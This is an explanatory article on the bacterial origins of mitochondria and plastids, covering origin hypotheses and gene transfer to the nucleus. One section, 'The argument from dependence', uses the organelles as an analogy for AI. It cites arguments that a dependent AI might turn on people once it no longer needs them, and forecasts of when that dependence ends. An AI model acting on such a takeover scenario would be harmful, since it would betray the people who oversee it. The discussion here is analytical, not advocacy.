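# Mitochondria, plastids and how hosts gained control of the bacteria inside them

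## What are mitochondria and plastids, and what are they supposed to show about dependence?

The cells of nearly every animal, plant and fungus contain mitochondria, small compartments that supply most of the cell's usable energy. Plants and algae also have plastids, a family of compartments that includes chloroplasts, where photosynthesis takes place. Both descend from bacteria that once lived on their own. Sørensen, Stiller and colleagues (2024), in *Protein import into bacterial endosymbionts and evolving organelles*, date the arrival of those bacteria inside other cells to more than 1.5 billion years ago. Mitochondria and plastids can no longer live outside a cell, and the cell's own genes supply nearly all of their proteins. Biologists have long asked how a free-living organism could become part of another. More recently, people have also used the case in a wider argument about what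 to expect of any party that cannot survive without another.

An organism's genome is its full set of DNA. Animals, plants, fungi and many single-celled creatures are eukaryotes, meaning their cells keep most of their DNA in a nucleus, a compartment with its own membrane. Bacteria and archaea, the two main groups of simpler microbes, have no nucleus. When one organism lives inside the cells or body of another, biologists call the outer one the host and the inner one the endosymbiont. An endosymbiont may help its host, harm it or do neither. The textbook chapter *Endosymbiosis* (2022) adds that the same pair can switch between these conditions when the environment changes. Vertical transmission is the passage of endosymbionts from a host to its offspring. Human mitochondria pass from mother to child this way, in the egg cell. An endosymbiont that can spread only by vertical transmission needs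 its host to reproduce in order to reach a new host.

Mitochondria are best known for breaking down food molecules with oxygen and storing the energy in ATP, the small molecule that powers most work in the cell. They also assemble iron–sulphur clusters, tiny metal-bearing parts that many proteins need, and supply the pathways that build amino acids and fats. In some species, mitochondria have lost most of these functions. Those of the gut parasite *Giardia* are shrunken and make no ATP, but they still produce iron–sulphur clusters. A very few species, such as the single-celled *Monocercomonoides*, have lost mitochondria altogether. Plastids use light to build sugars from carbon dioxide and water. They must have other uses too, because *Plant plastids* (2025) reports them in every plant, including parasitic ones.

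"Organelle" originally meant any small organ of a cell, whatever its origin (Gruber 2019, *What's in a name?*). Here it means a former endosymbiont that depends on many proteins encoded by the host's nuclear genes. Most biologists distinguish organelles from endosymbionts by whether they import such proteins.

### The evidence that they were bacteria

In 1883 the German botanist Andreas Schimper suggested in a footnote that green plants might have originated from the union of a colourless organism with a green one. Martin, Garg and Zimorski (2015), in *Endosymbiotic theories for eukaryote origin*, credit the first thorough argument to the Russian biologist Constantin Mereschkowsky, who in 1905 identified plastids as reduced cyanobacteria, the bacteria that photosynthesise much as plants do. He did not recognise that mitochondria also came from bacteria. Paul Portier in France and Ivan Wallin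 in the United States argued that they did, but Portier also claimed that mitochondria could grow outside the cell. He had almost certainly grown contaminating bacteria, and critics attacked him harshly. The eminent cell biologist Edmund Wilson called Mereschkowsky's scheme an "entertaining fantasy", and cell biologists kept rejecting the whole idea in print into the 1970s.

In 1967 the American biologist Lynn Sagan, later Lynn Margulis, revived the idea that mitochondria and plastids descend from bacteria, in a paper that fifteen journals had reportedly turned down. She proposed that the two came from separate bacteria, and that the eukaryotic flagellum, the whip-like tail of many swimming cells, came from a third. The flagellum proposal has found no support since, because resemblance to bacteria was not enough to establish a bacterial origin and the flagellum did not pass the further test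 that mitochondria and plastids passed.

That test came from DNA. Both organelles have their own genomes. Genes accumulate small changes as they are passed down, so two genes with a recent common ancestor differ less than two with a remote one. Chloroplast genes most closely resemble those of cyanobacteria. If the chloroplast had formed from the plant cell's own material, its genes would be expected to most closely resemble those in the plant's nucleus. Sato (2019), in *Complex origins of chloroplast membranes with photosynthetic machineries*, credits early comparisons by Robert Schwartz and Margaret Dayhoff, and by Michael Gray and Ford Doolittle, with the first such evidence.

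It took longer to work out which bacteria mitochondria came from. Martin and his co-authors quote the team that sequenced human mitochondrial DNA in 1981, who still thought that the endosymbiont might have been no closer to today's bacteria than to eukaryotes. Plant genes helped most, because plant mitochondrial DNA changes slowly and so preserves old resemblances better. According to *Origin and evolution of mitochondrial inner membrane composition* (2025), comparisons of plant mitochondrial genes for ribosomal RNA, a part of the machinery that builds proteins, led to the alphaproteobacteria, a large class of bacteria that includes free-living and parasitic species.

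Biologists still argue about which alphaproteobacterium gave rise to mitochondria, or whether the ancestor belonged to an unidentified sister group. They argue much less about whether mitochondria arose only once. Metamonads, single-celled organisms without ordinary mitochondria, had looked as if they might descend from a time before the merger. *Phylogenetic ancestry of Metamonada proteins points to a common origin of mitochondria* (2026) reports that genes of alphaproteobacterial type make up only about 0.5 per cent of the group's ancestral gene families, but 16 per cent of the families whose proteins work in its reduced organelles. We would expect this pattern if these organelles evolved from mitochondria. There is some dissent about plastids. Sato doubts that a single merger explains all of the chloroplast's membranes and photosynthetic machinery, and suggests that genes may have arrived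 from several sources at different times.

### How much of the bacterium is left

The bacteria that became mitochondria and plastids lived more than a billion years ago, so we can only roughly estimate how many genes they had from their living relatives. *Endosymbiosis* estimates that the ancestor of mitochondria had about 1,200 genes if it resembled *Rickettsia*, a genus of parasites that live inside animal cells. That is probably low for a bacterium newly arrived from outside a cell, because *Rickettsia* has lost many genes while living inside cells. Free-living alphaproteobacteria and cyanobacteria commonly have several thousand.

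Sørensen and colleagues report that mitochondrial genomes encode at most 66 proteins and plastid genomes at most 240. The 66 belong to *Andalucia godoyi*, a single-celled swimmer with the most bacteria-like mitochondrial DNA yet known. *MitoCOGs* (2014) lists six more predicted proteins of unknown function in the same genome, so the true maximum may be slightly higher. In *The draft nuclear genome sequence and predicted mitochondrial proteome of Andalucia godoyi* (2020), Gray, Burger and colleagues identified 864 genes in the organism's nuclear DNA whose products probably work in the mitochondrion. So even in this organism, the mitochondrion's own DNA encodes only about 7 per cent of its proteins.

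Human mitochondria are further along, with 37 genes in their DNA. Only 13 of these encode proteins, all of which are parts of the apparatus that makes ATP. The other 24 encode RNA molecules that the mitochondrion uses to build those proteins. All the remaining proteins in the mitochondrion, including the enzymes that copy and repair mitochondrial DNA, come from genes in the nucleus.

Many of the missing genes were lost altogether rather than transferred to the host. Most of the proteins now at work in mitochondria also show no clear sign of having come from the original bacterium. Gray and colleagues estimate that typically 10 to 20 per cent are clearly related to alphaproteobacterial proteins, with the rest coming from other bacteria, from the host itself, or from sources too altered to trace. The nuclear genome that now supplies the mitochondrion also differs from that of the cell that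 first took it in. That cell was most likely an archaeon, but Martin and colleagues point out that genes of bacterial origin now greatly outnumber archaeal ones in eukaryotes.

### The argument from dependence

Mitochondria and plastids look like a strong counterexample to what many people expect of a party that needs its host, which is that it will behave well only while it must and turn on the host once it can. A bacterium inside another cell is about as well placed to harm its host as a dependent party could be. It is already past the outer defences, it feeds on the cell's contents, and it can often divide faster than the cell. If the ancestor of mitochondria was a relative of *Rickettsia*, it may have come from a line of parasites.

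Yet the bacterium never turned on its host. It gradually lost the genes it would have needed to live alone, and each loss made it more dependent. Eventually the host's nucleus held the genes for maintaining the bacterium and copying its DNA. The same thing happened when a cyanobacterium, only distantly related to the first bacterium, entered a cell that already had mitochondria, so a single freak event cannot be the whole explanation. On this view, dependence can remove the dependent party's means of betrayal rather than just delay the betrayal, and that party ends up absorbed and subordinate.

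The argument has reached debates about AI because AI systems still rely on people to run power stations, make chips and repair machines. The forum essay *Why Humans and AI Must Co-Evolve into a Single Organism* cites mitochondria as a model for a lasting partnership. But Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, argues that such partnerships last only while the stronger side needs the weaker or controls its reproduction, and that people would be the weaker side if AI became far more capable than them. It is also unclear how long AI will rely on people. In *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, Ajeya Cotra, of the AI evaluator METR, thinks this reliance will more likely than not end within ten years, while the journalist Timothy B. Lee gives it less than a 10 per cent chance of ending within twenty.

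### Survival, control and gain

The story of the organelles combines three claims: the bacterium did not destroy its host, the host came to control the bacterium, and both gained. Anyone who finds the story reassuring probably has all three in mind. Each claim needs its own evidence because it can be true without the others.

Host survival is the easiest to establish, since almost all living eukaryotes have mitochondria or some remnant of them. But it is a weak result, because bacteria that wiped out their hosts left no organelles to study, and many harmful endosymbionts leave their hosts alive. A vertically transmitted parasite has no descendants if its host has none, which limits the harm it does but doesn't eliminate it. Some bacteria that live in the single-celled *Paramecium* persist because their presence leads to the death of cells that lack them. *Endosymbiosis* offers them as proof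 that an endosymbiont can persist without benefiting its host, and mentions a proposal that the first mitochondria did something similar. A host can therefore survive while having little control over the bacteria inside it.

The host controls a bacterium when it regulates the bacterium's division, number, location and survival. The gene counts make host control very plausible, since a mitochondrion that encodes only 13 proteins can do little without the nucleus. But a bacterium could depend on its host for every amino acid and still divide at its own pace, harming the host. So showing control requires evidence that the host regulates division and survival, not just that it supplies what the bacterium needs.

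A host can depend heavily on an organism living inside it without absorbing it. Many corals cannot complete their lives without the algae they house. But the algae survive more easily alone than the corals do, many corals pick up new algae in each generation, and one coral may house several kinds. Gruber therefore counts the algae as separate species. Mitochondria reproduce only as part of the eukaryote's life cycle and cannot split off into a new species by themselves, so he counts a human mitochondrion as human. His test for absorption is useful because it does not depend on how many genes moved or which partner benefited more.

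The claim that people most often assume without evidence is that a partner gained from the relationship. Testing it requires comparing how the partner did with how it would have done alone, which nobody can observe for cells that lived more than a billion years ago. For the bacterium, it is also unclear what to count as a gain, because copies of mitochondrial DNA exist in huge numbers but most of the ancestor's genes are gone.

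The fact that neither side can now live without the other does not show that the host gained from the partnership, as is usually assumed. *Endosymbiosis* explains why with a scenario that needs only two accidents. Suppose a cell carries a bacterium that is a mild burden to it, and both can make some essential product, such as iron–sulphur clusters. A mutation destroys the host's ability to make them. Ordinarily that would be fatal, but the bacterium's supply covers the loss, so the mutation can spread, most easily in a small population, where chance matters more and selection less. Then one gene that the bacterium needs moves to the host's nucleus, and the bacterium's own copy decays. Each now needs the other to survive, but the host still bears the original burden and has also lost an ability. If an experimenter removed the bacterium at this stage, the host would die, but that would not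 show whether the host had been better off before the two met.

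## Did the association begin as partnership, predation or infection?

Biologists disagree about how the ancestor of mitochondria came to live inside another cell. Some think that the two cells first lived side by side and fed on each other's waste. Others think that the host swallowed the bacterium and failed to digest it, or that the bacterium entered as a parasite. Zachar and Boza (2020), in *Endosymbiosis before eukaryotes*, warn that the relationship need not have begun as a partnership just because mitochondria now supply their hosts with energy. Many symbioses that benefit both sides today grew out of exploitation, and no living organism preserves the early stages of this one.

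### The host

Most biologists now think the host was an archaeon related to the Asgard group. Researchers discovered this group in 2015 by sequencing DNA from deep marine sediment, years before anyone grew a member of it. According to *Asgard archaea* (Schleper and Rodrigues-Oliveira, 2026), these microbes carry hundreds of genes previously seen only in eukaryotes. Some encode parts of a cytoskeleton, the internal scaffolding that shapes a cell and moves its membrane. The few Asgard archaea in culture are no larger than ordinary archaea, but their cells have protrusions supported by this scaffolding.

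Tobiasson, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Dominant contribution of Asgard archaea to eukaryogenesis*, compared widespread eukaryotic gene families with those of more than 47,000 bacterial and archaeal genomes, and calculated which group each family most probably came from. Across the 4,290 sets of related genes with a reasonably clear origin, Asgard archaea received half of the statistical weight. Alphaproteobacteria received a small share, mostly for genes involved in energy metabolism and iron–sulphur clusters. This seems to conflict with Martin and colleagues' point that eukaryotes have more bacterial genes than archaeal ones. Sampling probably explains part of the difference, since Tobiasson and colleagues had many more Asgard genomes and left out genes found in only a few eukaryotes, which may have arrived late.

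If the host was an Asgard archaeon, eukaryotic membranes need explaining, because archaea build their membranes from different lipids than bacteria do, and eukaryotes have the bacterial kind. The host's descendants may have replaced their lipids. Alternatively, some biologists propose that a bacterium first took in an archaeon, which became the nucleus, and later took in the ancestor of mitochondria. That would explain the membranes but requires an extra merger. Some archaea, including some Asgard archaea, have genes for making lipids with bacterial-style bonds, which makes the problem a little less severe.

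### Did the mitochondrion come before other complex features?

Besides mitochondria, eukaryotes have a nucleus, internal membranes and an elaborate cytoskeleton. Some biologists argue that the mitochondrion came before these features and supplied the energy that a large, complex cell needs. Others argue that the host was already complex. The order matters because a simple archaeon would have had few ways to swallow a bacterium.

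Kay, Spang and colleagues (2025), in *Dated gene duplications elucidate the evolutionary assembly of eukaryotes*, tried to settle the order by dating gene duplications. After a gene duplicates, one copy can keep its old job while the other takes on a new one. The copies then change separately, so the number of differences between them gives a date for the duplication if fossils can fix the rate of change. The team obtained dated trees for 135 gene families, 95 of archaeal and 40 of bacterial origin, and arrived at this timetable:

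| Event | Estimated date, billions of years ago |
|---|---|
| Host's lineage splits from its closest known archaeal relatives | 3.05–2.79 |
| Duplications begin in genes for actin, a main cytoskeleton protein | about 2.8 |
| Mitochondrial lineage splits from its closest known bacterial relatives | 2.37–2.13 |
| Symbiosis already under way | about 2.2 |
| Last common ancestor of all living eukaryotes | 1.80–1.67 |

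Kay and colleagues inferred the timing of the alphaproteobacterium's arrival from the start of a run of duplications in the genes it contributed, not from any single duplication. Duplicate genes accumulate much more readily in eukaryotes than in bacteria, so the run suggests that these genes had begun to evolve in a new setting. The earliest examples include genes for parts of the machinery that brings proteins into mitochondria. By then, 85 per cent of the dated duplications in archaeal genes had happened, including many in genes involved in the cytoskeleton, internal membranes and nucleus.

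The team therefore rejects the view that the mitochondrion came first. Vosseberg, van Hooff and colleagues had already found signs of a late mitochondrion in *Timing the origin of eukaryotic cellular complexity with ancient duplications*. They compared branch lengths in gene trees, which give the order of events but not their dates. In 2021, Tria and colleagues had used gene duplications to argue for an early mitochondrion.

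The new dates have limits, because a duplication shows only the earliest time at which a gene copy could have taken on its present job. An old duplication in a cytoskeleton gene therefore does not prove that the host had a modern cytoskeleton by then. The method also excludes genes that exist only in eukaryotes, such as those for nuclear pores. But the broad order of the dates stayed the same when the team varied the family tree and the fossil dates, and it is hard to reconcile with the idea that the host was still a simple archaeon when the bacterium arrived.

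### Feeding on each other's waste

In 1998 William Martin and Miklós Müller proposed the hydrogen hypothesis. Where there is no oxygen, some bacteria live by fermentation and give off hydrogen, which stalls fermentation if it builds up. Methanogens, which are archaea that make methane, use up hydrogen by combining it with carbon dioxide. A methanogen next to such a bacterium gets food and keeps the bacterium's fermentation going, a relationship biologists call syntrophy. Martin and Müller suggested that an archaeon came to depend on a bacterium's hydrogen and ended up with the bacterium inside it, and that this merger was the first step towards eukaryotes.

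Biologists have since ruled out a methanogenic host, and the dates from Kay and colleagues are evidence against the merger having come first. The idea that the partners exchanged waste survives in several versions. An updated hydrogen hypothesis has a different archaeal host. In the reverse-flow hypothesis, the host gave off hydrogen or similar compounds and the bacterium consumed them. In a third version, the partners passed sulphur compounds back and forth. *Chimeric origins and dynamic evolution of central carbon metabolism in eukaryotes* (Santana-Molina, Williams and colleagues, 2025) describes metabolic exchange between an Asgard host and an alphaproteobacterium as the basis of the current leading hypotheses.

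Some circumstantial evidence supports this idea. At least some Asgard archaea live in close association with bacteria, and their genes suggest that they can produce hydrogen. Oborník (2022), in *Organellar Evolution*, lists several single-celled eukaryotes whose mitochondria still make hydrogen, although these mitochondria may have changed later, since mitochondria adapt quickly to new surroundings. The timing also fits, because the symbiosis began at about the time oxygen first built up in the air, and most of the ocean stayed without oxygen for another billion years or so.

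A sharper objection is that a bacterium kept for its hydrogen would have lost its genes for respiration. Ball, Baurain and colleagues (2025), in *Obligate intracellular bacterial pathogens as major players in the metabolic integration of organelles*, point out that bacteria inside cells quickly lose genes they do not use. Alphaproteobacteria that can both respire and make hydrogen do each under different conditions. Inside a host that avoided oxygen, the bacterium would have had no use for its respiratory genes, and mitochondria could never have got them back. Cyanobacteria that live inside certain algae and supply them with nitrogen have similarly lost genes essential for ordinary photosynthesis. The objection is serious if the host lived permanently without oxygen, but weaker if it moved in and out of oxygenated water, because the bacterium would then have needed both respiration and hydrogen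 production.

Any long exchange also has to withstand cheats, mutants that take what others release and give nothing back. Boza, Barabás and colleagues (2023), in *Eco-evolutionary modelling of microbial syntrophy indicates the robustness of cross-feeding over cross-facilitation*, modelled two species that live on separate foods and each release a product that helps the other. They then introduced a mutant of one species that released nothing. If the product was waste, the mutant that kept it in died at a higher rate than its parent and could not spread. If the product was an enzyme that digested food outside the cell, the mutant saved the resources needed to make it, still ate the food that other cells' enzymes had released, and drove its parent to extinction. The same could then happen in the other species, and the mutual help would disappear.

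This favours waste exchange over other kinds of microbial partnership, but much of the result depends on assuming that the cheat has a higher death rate. Boza and colleagues acknowledge that this is why the producers survive, and that they would survive for the same reason even if the species did not feed on each other. When the team gave the cheat a lower death rate instead, it usually took over. The model also assumes steady food supplies and just two species in well-mixed surroundings, whereas most microbes live in crowded films of many species, where one partner can easily replace another. Even in the model, when both species could evolve, mutual feeding took hold only if it was already above a threshold at the start.

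The biggest gap in the syntrophy hypothesis is that it doesn't explain how one cell got inside the other. Syntrophy is extremely common among microbes, yet Zachar and Boza know of no other case in which it led one microbe to live permanently inside another. An archaeon's protrusions might have trapped a bacterium, but the bacterium would still have been outside the cell.

### Swallowing prey

One cell is known to enter another only by predation or infection, and neither benefits both cells at first. Many single-celled eukaryotes eat by phagocytosis, in which a cell wraps its membrane around a smaller cell, seals it in a bubble and digests it. If some bacteria resisted digestion, they would have ended up living inside the predator without any prior partnership.

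Zachar and Boza discuss a version they call farming. A host that keeps some of its prey alive has a store of food for lean times. It may grow more slowly than its competitors while food is plentiful, but it survives shortages that kill them. A lineage of farming hosts could therefore do better over many seasons, even though keeping prey put it at a disadvantage in most of them. The prey can also benefit if conditions outside the host are bad enough.

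The captured bacteria would also have had to divide at about the same rate as the host. If they divided more slowly, each host division would leave fewer of them per cell until none remained, and if they divided faster, they would eventually burst the host. New captures could make up some of the losses, but Zachar and Boza think the bacteria must have been able to multiply inside the host for the association to last.

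The main difficulty with the predation hypothesis is that nobody has found an archaeon that eats by phagocytosis. Kay and colleagues' dates support the hypothesis slightly. Phagocytosis in living eukaryotes requires branched actin filaments, and the two genes most closely tied to the branching arose by duplication 2.90–2.47 and 2.72–2.06 billion years ago. The host may therefore have had some of the machinery for phagocytosis by the time the symbiosis began. But the cell's digestive compartments developed at about the same time as the symbiosis, and the team could not tell which came first.

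### Invasion by a parasite

The most detailed case for a parasitic origin is Wang and Wu's (2014) *Phylogenomic Reconstruction Indicates Mitochondrial Ancestor Was an Energy Parasite*. Starting with 427,186 genes from 30 eukaryotes, they identified 394 gene families that probably came from the mitochondrion, judging by their position among alphaproteobacterial genes in evolutionary trees. Together, these families describe the last common ancestor of today's mitochondria. That ancestor was already an organelle, so reconstructing it reveals little about how the association began.

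Wang and Wu looked further back by reconstructing the last ancestor that mitochondria shared with living bacteria. They sequenced five more bacteria of the order Rickettsiales, the mostly intracellular group that includes *Rickettsia*, and built a family tree of 49 alphaproteobacteria and six eukaryotes. For each gene family, they recorded which living species had it and calculated the probability that the shared ancestor had it too.

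The reconstructed bacterium had 887 groups of related genes, or roughly 1,100 to 1,300 genes, which is typical of bacteria that can live only inside cells. It probably had a flagellum and could swim. It could not make most of its own amino acids and must have taken them from a host. Wang and Wu also calculated a probability of 0.93 that it had a transporter for importing ATP from the host in exchange for ADP, the spent form of the molecule. *Rickettsia* and the chlamydiae, another group of intracellular bacteria, use such transporters to take energy from their hosts. Today's mitochondria have an unrelated carrier that exports ATP to the rest of the cell.

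Wang and Wu concluded that the bacterium began as an energy parasite and gave the host nothing at first. If so, benefits such as hydrogen might help explain why the parasite later became useful, but they can't explain how the association started.

The figure of 0.93 is less certain than it looks, because it depends on a family tree that places mitochondria inside the Rickettsiales. Ball and colleagues judge that, on recent evidence, mitochondria are at best a sister group of that order, and Kay and colleagues place them beside the alphaproteobacteria as a whole. If Kay and colleagues are right, the ancestor that mitochondria shared with living bacteria also gave rise to many free-living species, and we could infer little about that ancestor from a transporter found in the Rickettsiales.

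The transporter's function is also uncertain. Some members of its family import the building blocks of DNA and RNA instead of exchanging ATP for ADP. Wang and Wu favored ATP/ADP exchange because they thought the ancestor could make those building blocks itself. Their statistical method had indicated that it could not, but they overruled that result because they considered it very unlikely that one family of Rickettsiales had acquired all 18 necessary genes while living inside cells. Their argument is reasonable, but the conclusion that the ancestor stole energy depends heavily on it.

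Even a correct reconstruction would describe the bacterium when its lineage split from its relatives, and the bacterium may have entered the host much later. The early Rickettsiales also may not have been parasites that could live only inside cells. Ball and colleagues cite evidence that the oldest branches lived on the surface of other cells or could do without a host, and that several lineages moved inside cells independently. They still think that the ancestor of mitochondria resembled an intracellular pathogen, since such bacteria can already survive a host's defences. But they doubt that it relied on importing ATP, a dependence that would have kept it a parasite. They suggest that it could live with its host for long periods, harming or helping it depending on circumstances, and that it may have helped by using up oxygen that was poisonous to the host.

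Zachar and Boza also raise a difficulty about the host, because no known bacterium parasitises archaea. This objection would be strong if the host had been an ordinary archaeon, but it is weaker if the host already had many eukaryotic features, since many bacteria parasitise eukaryotes.

### Plastids

The origin of plastids is easier to work out, because the host was already a eukaryote and could probably eat by phagocytosis. Most biologists think it swallowed a cyanobacterium and kept it for its photosynthesis. Oborník adds that the bacterium may have resisted digestion until the host could no longer do without it. Permanent plastids may have developed from temporary ones, which a predator takes from its prey, uses for a while and then digests. He compares keeping a permanent plastid to keeping a cow for milk, because the host still feeds on the plastid, but gradually.

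Cyanobacteria, however, are poorly equipped for life inside a predator and have few ways of exchanging materials with one. Ball and colleagues think that the cyanobacterium that became the plastid had help from chlamydiae. The nuclear genomes of plants and their algal relatives contain 600 to 700 genes from the cyanobacterium and another 50 to somewhat over 100 that appear to have come from chlamydiae. Under the "ménage à trois" hypothesis, chlamydiae lived in the same host and supplied genes that neither the host nor the cyanobacterium had.

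The proposed sequence begins with ADP-glucose, a form of sugar that cyanobacteria make but eukaryotes do not normally use. Chlamydiae released an enzyme into the host cell, and this enzyme could add the sugar to the host's carbohydrate stores. A host transporter could carry the sugar out of the cyanobacterium, so the host could store it by day without disturbing the rest of its chemistry. But the cyanobacterium would then have run short of energy at night. A chlamydial gene for an ATP importer, passed to the cyanobacterium, would have let it take ATP from the host until morning. Once the useful chlamydial genes had reached the host's nucleus, the chlamydiae had no further role and disappeared.

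Plants still use these importers to bring ATP into their plastids at night. So a transporter of the same general type now serves an organelle that feeds its host, which is another reason for caution about Wang and Wu's conclusion.

The evidence that chlamydial genes arrived early is fairly good, since all three main branches of plants and their algal relatives share several of them. Of the seven protein subunits that make the amino acid tryptophan in these organisms, two are chlamydial in origin and a third is chlamydial in red algae. It is much harder to show that chlamydiae and the cyanobacterium ever lived and worked together in one cell. Separate infections over a long period could have left many of the same genes, which would fit Sato's suggestion of several sources. Help from pathogens is also not always necessary, since the amoeba *Paulinella* acquired a photosynthetic compartment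 from a different cyanobacterium much later, apparently without any. Ball and colleagues reply that this compartment exchanges materials with its host differently from true plastids.

### What each origin would mean for the argument

The argument from dependence would be strongest if mitochondria began as parasites. A bacterium that could invade its host and live off its energy would have ended up with most of its surviving genes in the host's nucleus, so a hostile start would not prevent the host from later gaining control. But the parasite would have harmed the host first, and nobody can tell how many other infected lineages died out before one brought its parasite under control.

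If the host swallowed the bacterium, its later control over the bacterium is much easier to explain, because the host had the advantage from the start. Plastids most likely began this way, which makes them a weaker second example than they first appear. They show that a host can absorb a bacterium it has captured, but not that it can subdue one that attacked it.

If the association began as an exchange of waste, it would set a different precedent. Neither cell would have needed to restrain the other at first, because a cell that held back its waste would have harmed itself. There would have been no early threat of cheating for later dependence to remove. The precedent would also be discouraging for the partner that moved in, since the bacterium would have lost its independence despite entering a fair exchange.

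The evidence does not yet show whether mitochondria began as partners, prey or parasites, and these histories may overlap. A bacterium could have fed on a host's waste, infected it when conditions changed and survived being eaten. A tamed parasite is a plausible origin, especially if the host was complex, but the idea is too uncertain for the argument to rely on it much.

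## How did the genes move to the nucleus, and why did some stay behind?

The bacterium that became the mitochondrion had thousands of genes, and nearly all of them have since disappeared from the organelle, most of them early. In *Mitochondrial genomes revisited*, Butenko, Lukeš and colleagues (2024) estimate that the mitochondria of the last common ancestor of living eukaryotes still had at least 69 protein-coding genes. Some lineages have since lost almost none of these, most have lost many, and a few have no mitochondrial DNA at all.

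*Cytonuclear integration and coevolution* (Sloan, Warren and colleagues, 2018) distinguishes three ways that genes disappear from organelles: outright loss, transfer and replacement. In outright loss, nothing takes the gene's place. A bacterium inside a cell has no use for swimming, for example, so mutations that destroy its genes for a flagellum do no harm. In a transfer, a copy of the gene settles in the nucleus and does the same job from there. In a replacement, a different nuclear gene takes over the job. That gene may have belonged to the host all along or come from another microbe.

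Other genes have often replaced the mitochondrion's original bacterial ones. In the ancestor of seed plants, a protein from the host's own ribosomes replaced its counterpart in the mitochondrion's ribosomes. In nearly all eukaryotes, the enzyme that copies mitochondrial genes into RNA resembles a viral enzyme, and only the jakobids, the group that includes *Andalucia*, still have what is probably the original bacterial version. Butenko and colleagues count at least 17 separate times that a lineage lost a set of bacterial genes for finishing one respiratory protein, typically with a single nuclear gene replacing them. Sloan and colleagues know of no case in which a gene for transfer RNA, the molecule that brings amino acids to the ribosome, moved to the nucleus and kept working. When mitochondria lose these genes, they generally import the host's transfer RNA.

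Many of the transferred genes now make proteins for parts of the cell other than the organelle, and many of the organelle's proteins did not come from the bacterium. The number of bacterial genes in the nucleus is therefore a poor measure of how much control the host has over the organelle.

### One transfer, step by step

A transfer begins when an organelle breaks open. Cells regularly dismantle old or damaged mitochondria and plastids, and some of their DNA spills into the surrounding fluid and drifts into the nucleus.

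The DNA then has to join a chromosome. Chromosomes sometimes break across both strands, and when the cell's repair machinery rejoins the ends, it can seal a stray piece of organelle DNA into the gap. These pieces can be very large. Chromosome 2 of thale cress, a small plant that geneticists often study, contains a stretch of mitochondrial DNA 620,000 letters long. In experiments described in the Max Planck Society's *Rapid DNA repair keeps genome stable*, Enrique Gonzalez-Duran and Ralph Bock found that this repair machinery has a key role in how often plastid genes enter the nucleus. When repair is slower, breaks stay open longer and can trap more DNA. An insertion can also damage the host by interrupting a gene it needs.

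Most insertions never become active genes, because the nucleus reads genes differently from an organelle. To become active, the new copy needs a promoter, a stretch of DNA where the nucleus's machinery starts reading. The copy may land next to one by chance, or a later rearrangement may bring them together. For its protein to work in the organelle, the gene usually also needs to encode a targeting signal, an extra stretch at the start of the protein that directs it there. Some genes have acquired one from a neighbouring nuclear gene. Others may already have something similar, since Butenko and colleagues found likely targeting signals inside a handful of ribosomal proteins that mitochondria still make themselves.

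Some organelles edit the RNA copies of their genes before building proteins from them, so a gene that moved to the nucleus in its unedited form would produce the wrong protein. There is evidence that mitochondria in flowering plants first copied an edited RNA back into their own DNA, and that the corrected gene moved to the nucleus later.

Once the nuclear copy works, the cell has two sources of the same protein, so either copy can mutate without much harm. Sloan and colleagues report that this stage can last for tens of millions of years. If the nuclear copy fails, the working gene is again only in the organelle, though a later insertion can restart the process. The transfer is complete if the organelle's copy fails instead and cells with the failed version take over the population, leaving the organelle dependent on the nucleus for one more protein.

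### Measuring how often DNA reaches the nucleus

In 1990 Peter Thorsness and Thomas Fox measured how often mitochondrial DNA escapes to the nucleus in yeast. They used a strain whose nucleus lacked a working copy of *URA3*, a gene yeast needs to make uracil, a building block of RNA. They then put a plasmid, a small ring of DNA, carrying a working *URA3* into the mitochondria. The gene didn't function there, so a cell could grow without added uracil only if the plasmid escaped to the nucleus. This happened in about 2 of every 100,000 cells per generation.

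The same plasmid carried a mitochondrial gene that yeast needs for respiration, so Thorsness and Fox could also look for movement from the nucleus into the mitochondria. This was at least 100,000 times rarer than movement in the opposite direction, or at most about one cell in five billion per generation.

According to *Molecular Poltergeists*, this experiment measured how often DNA reached the nucleus, not how often it joined a chromosome, because the plasmid could survive in the nucleus on its own. The experiment also missed any fragment that did not include all of *URA3*. A follow-up, *Nuclear mutations in Saccharomyces cerevisiae that affect the escape of DNA* (1993), placed a different nuclear gene in the yeast's working mitochondrial DNA instead of on a plasmid, and that gene escaped readily too. The study also isolated 21 nuclear mutants to look for host genes that influence the escape.

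Two teams published similar experiments on tobacco in 2003 that measured insertion into chromosomes. Huang, Ayliffe and Timmis added a gene for resistance to the antibiotic kanamycin to the plastid's DNA. They designed the gene to work only in the nucleus, then fertilised ordinary plants with pollen from the modified ones. Tobacco seedlings normally get their plastids from the mother, so a seedling could inherit resistance only if the gene had moved into the pollen's nuclear DNA. Of about 250,000 seedlings, 16 were resistant and passed the gene on as a nuclear gene, a rate of about one transfer per 16,000 pollen grains.

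Stegemann and colleagues instead regrew plants from body cells exposed to an antibiotic, and found one transfer in about five million cells. The two results may differ because plastids break down as pollen forms, which would release much more DNA than a leaf cell does. *Nuclear Integrants of Organellar DNA Contribute to Genome Structure and Evolution* compares these rates and notes that all are probably too low, because each experiment could detect only DNA that included the marker gene. Mild heat or cold raises the transfer rate.

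DNA moves into the nucleus quickly, but many of the newly transferred genes are quickly lost. Sheppard and Timmis (2009), in *Instability of Plastid DNA in the Nuclear Genome*, followed nine of the tobacco lines in which offspring did not inherit resistance in the expected proportions, and traced this to deletion of the transferred gene. In four lines, different parts of the same plant gave different results, so the gene had apparently been deleted as the plant grew.

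People carry the same kind of insertions. *Liberties of the genome* reports 766 pieces of mitochondrial DNA in the standard human genome sequence, and another 141 sites that differed among 999 people from 20 populations. Wei, Schon and colleagues (2022), in *Nuclear-embedded mitochondrial DNA sequences in 66,083 human genomes*, found 1,637 different insertions. More than 99 per cent of people had at least one, and one person in eight had an extremely rare one, which is probably recent because so few people share it. Veeraragavan, Johansen and Johnston, in *Evolution and maintenance of mtDNA gene content across eukaryotes*, cite this work as evidence that mitochondrial DNA still enters human chromosomes on the timescale of generations.

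### From rare events to a steady supply

Even a rate of one in 16,000 gives a species many chances to move a gene. If a million plants each produced one seedling a year, with one pollen grain contributing to each seedling, a given plastid gene would enter the nucleus in about 62 seedlings every year at the tobacco rate. If only one insertion in a million gained a working promoter and targeting signal, the population would still produce a working nuclear copy about once every 16,000 years, or about 625 times in ten million years.

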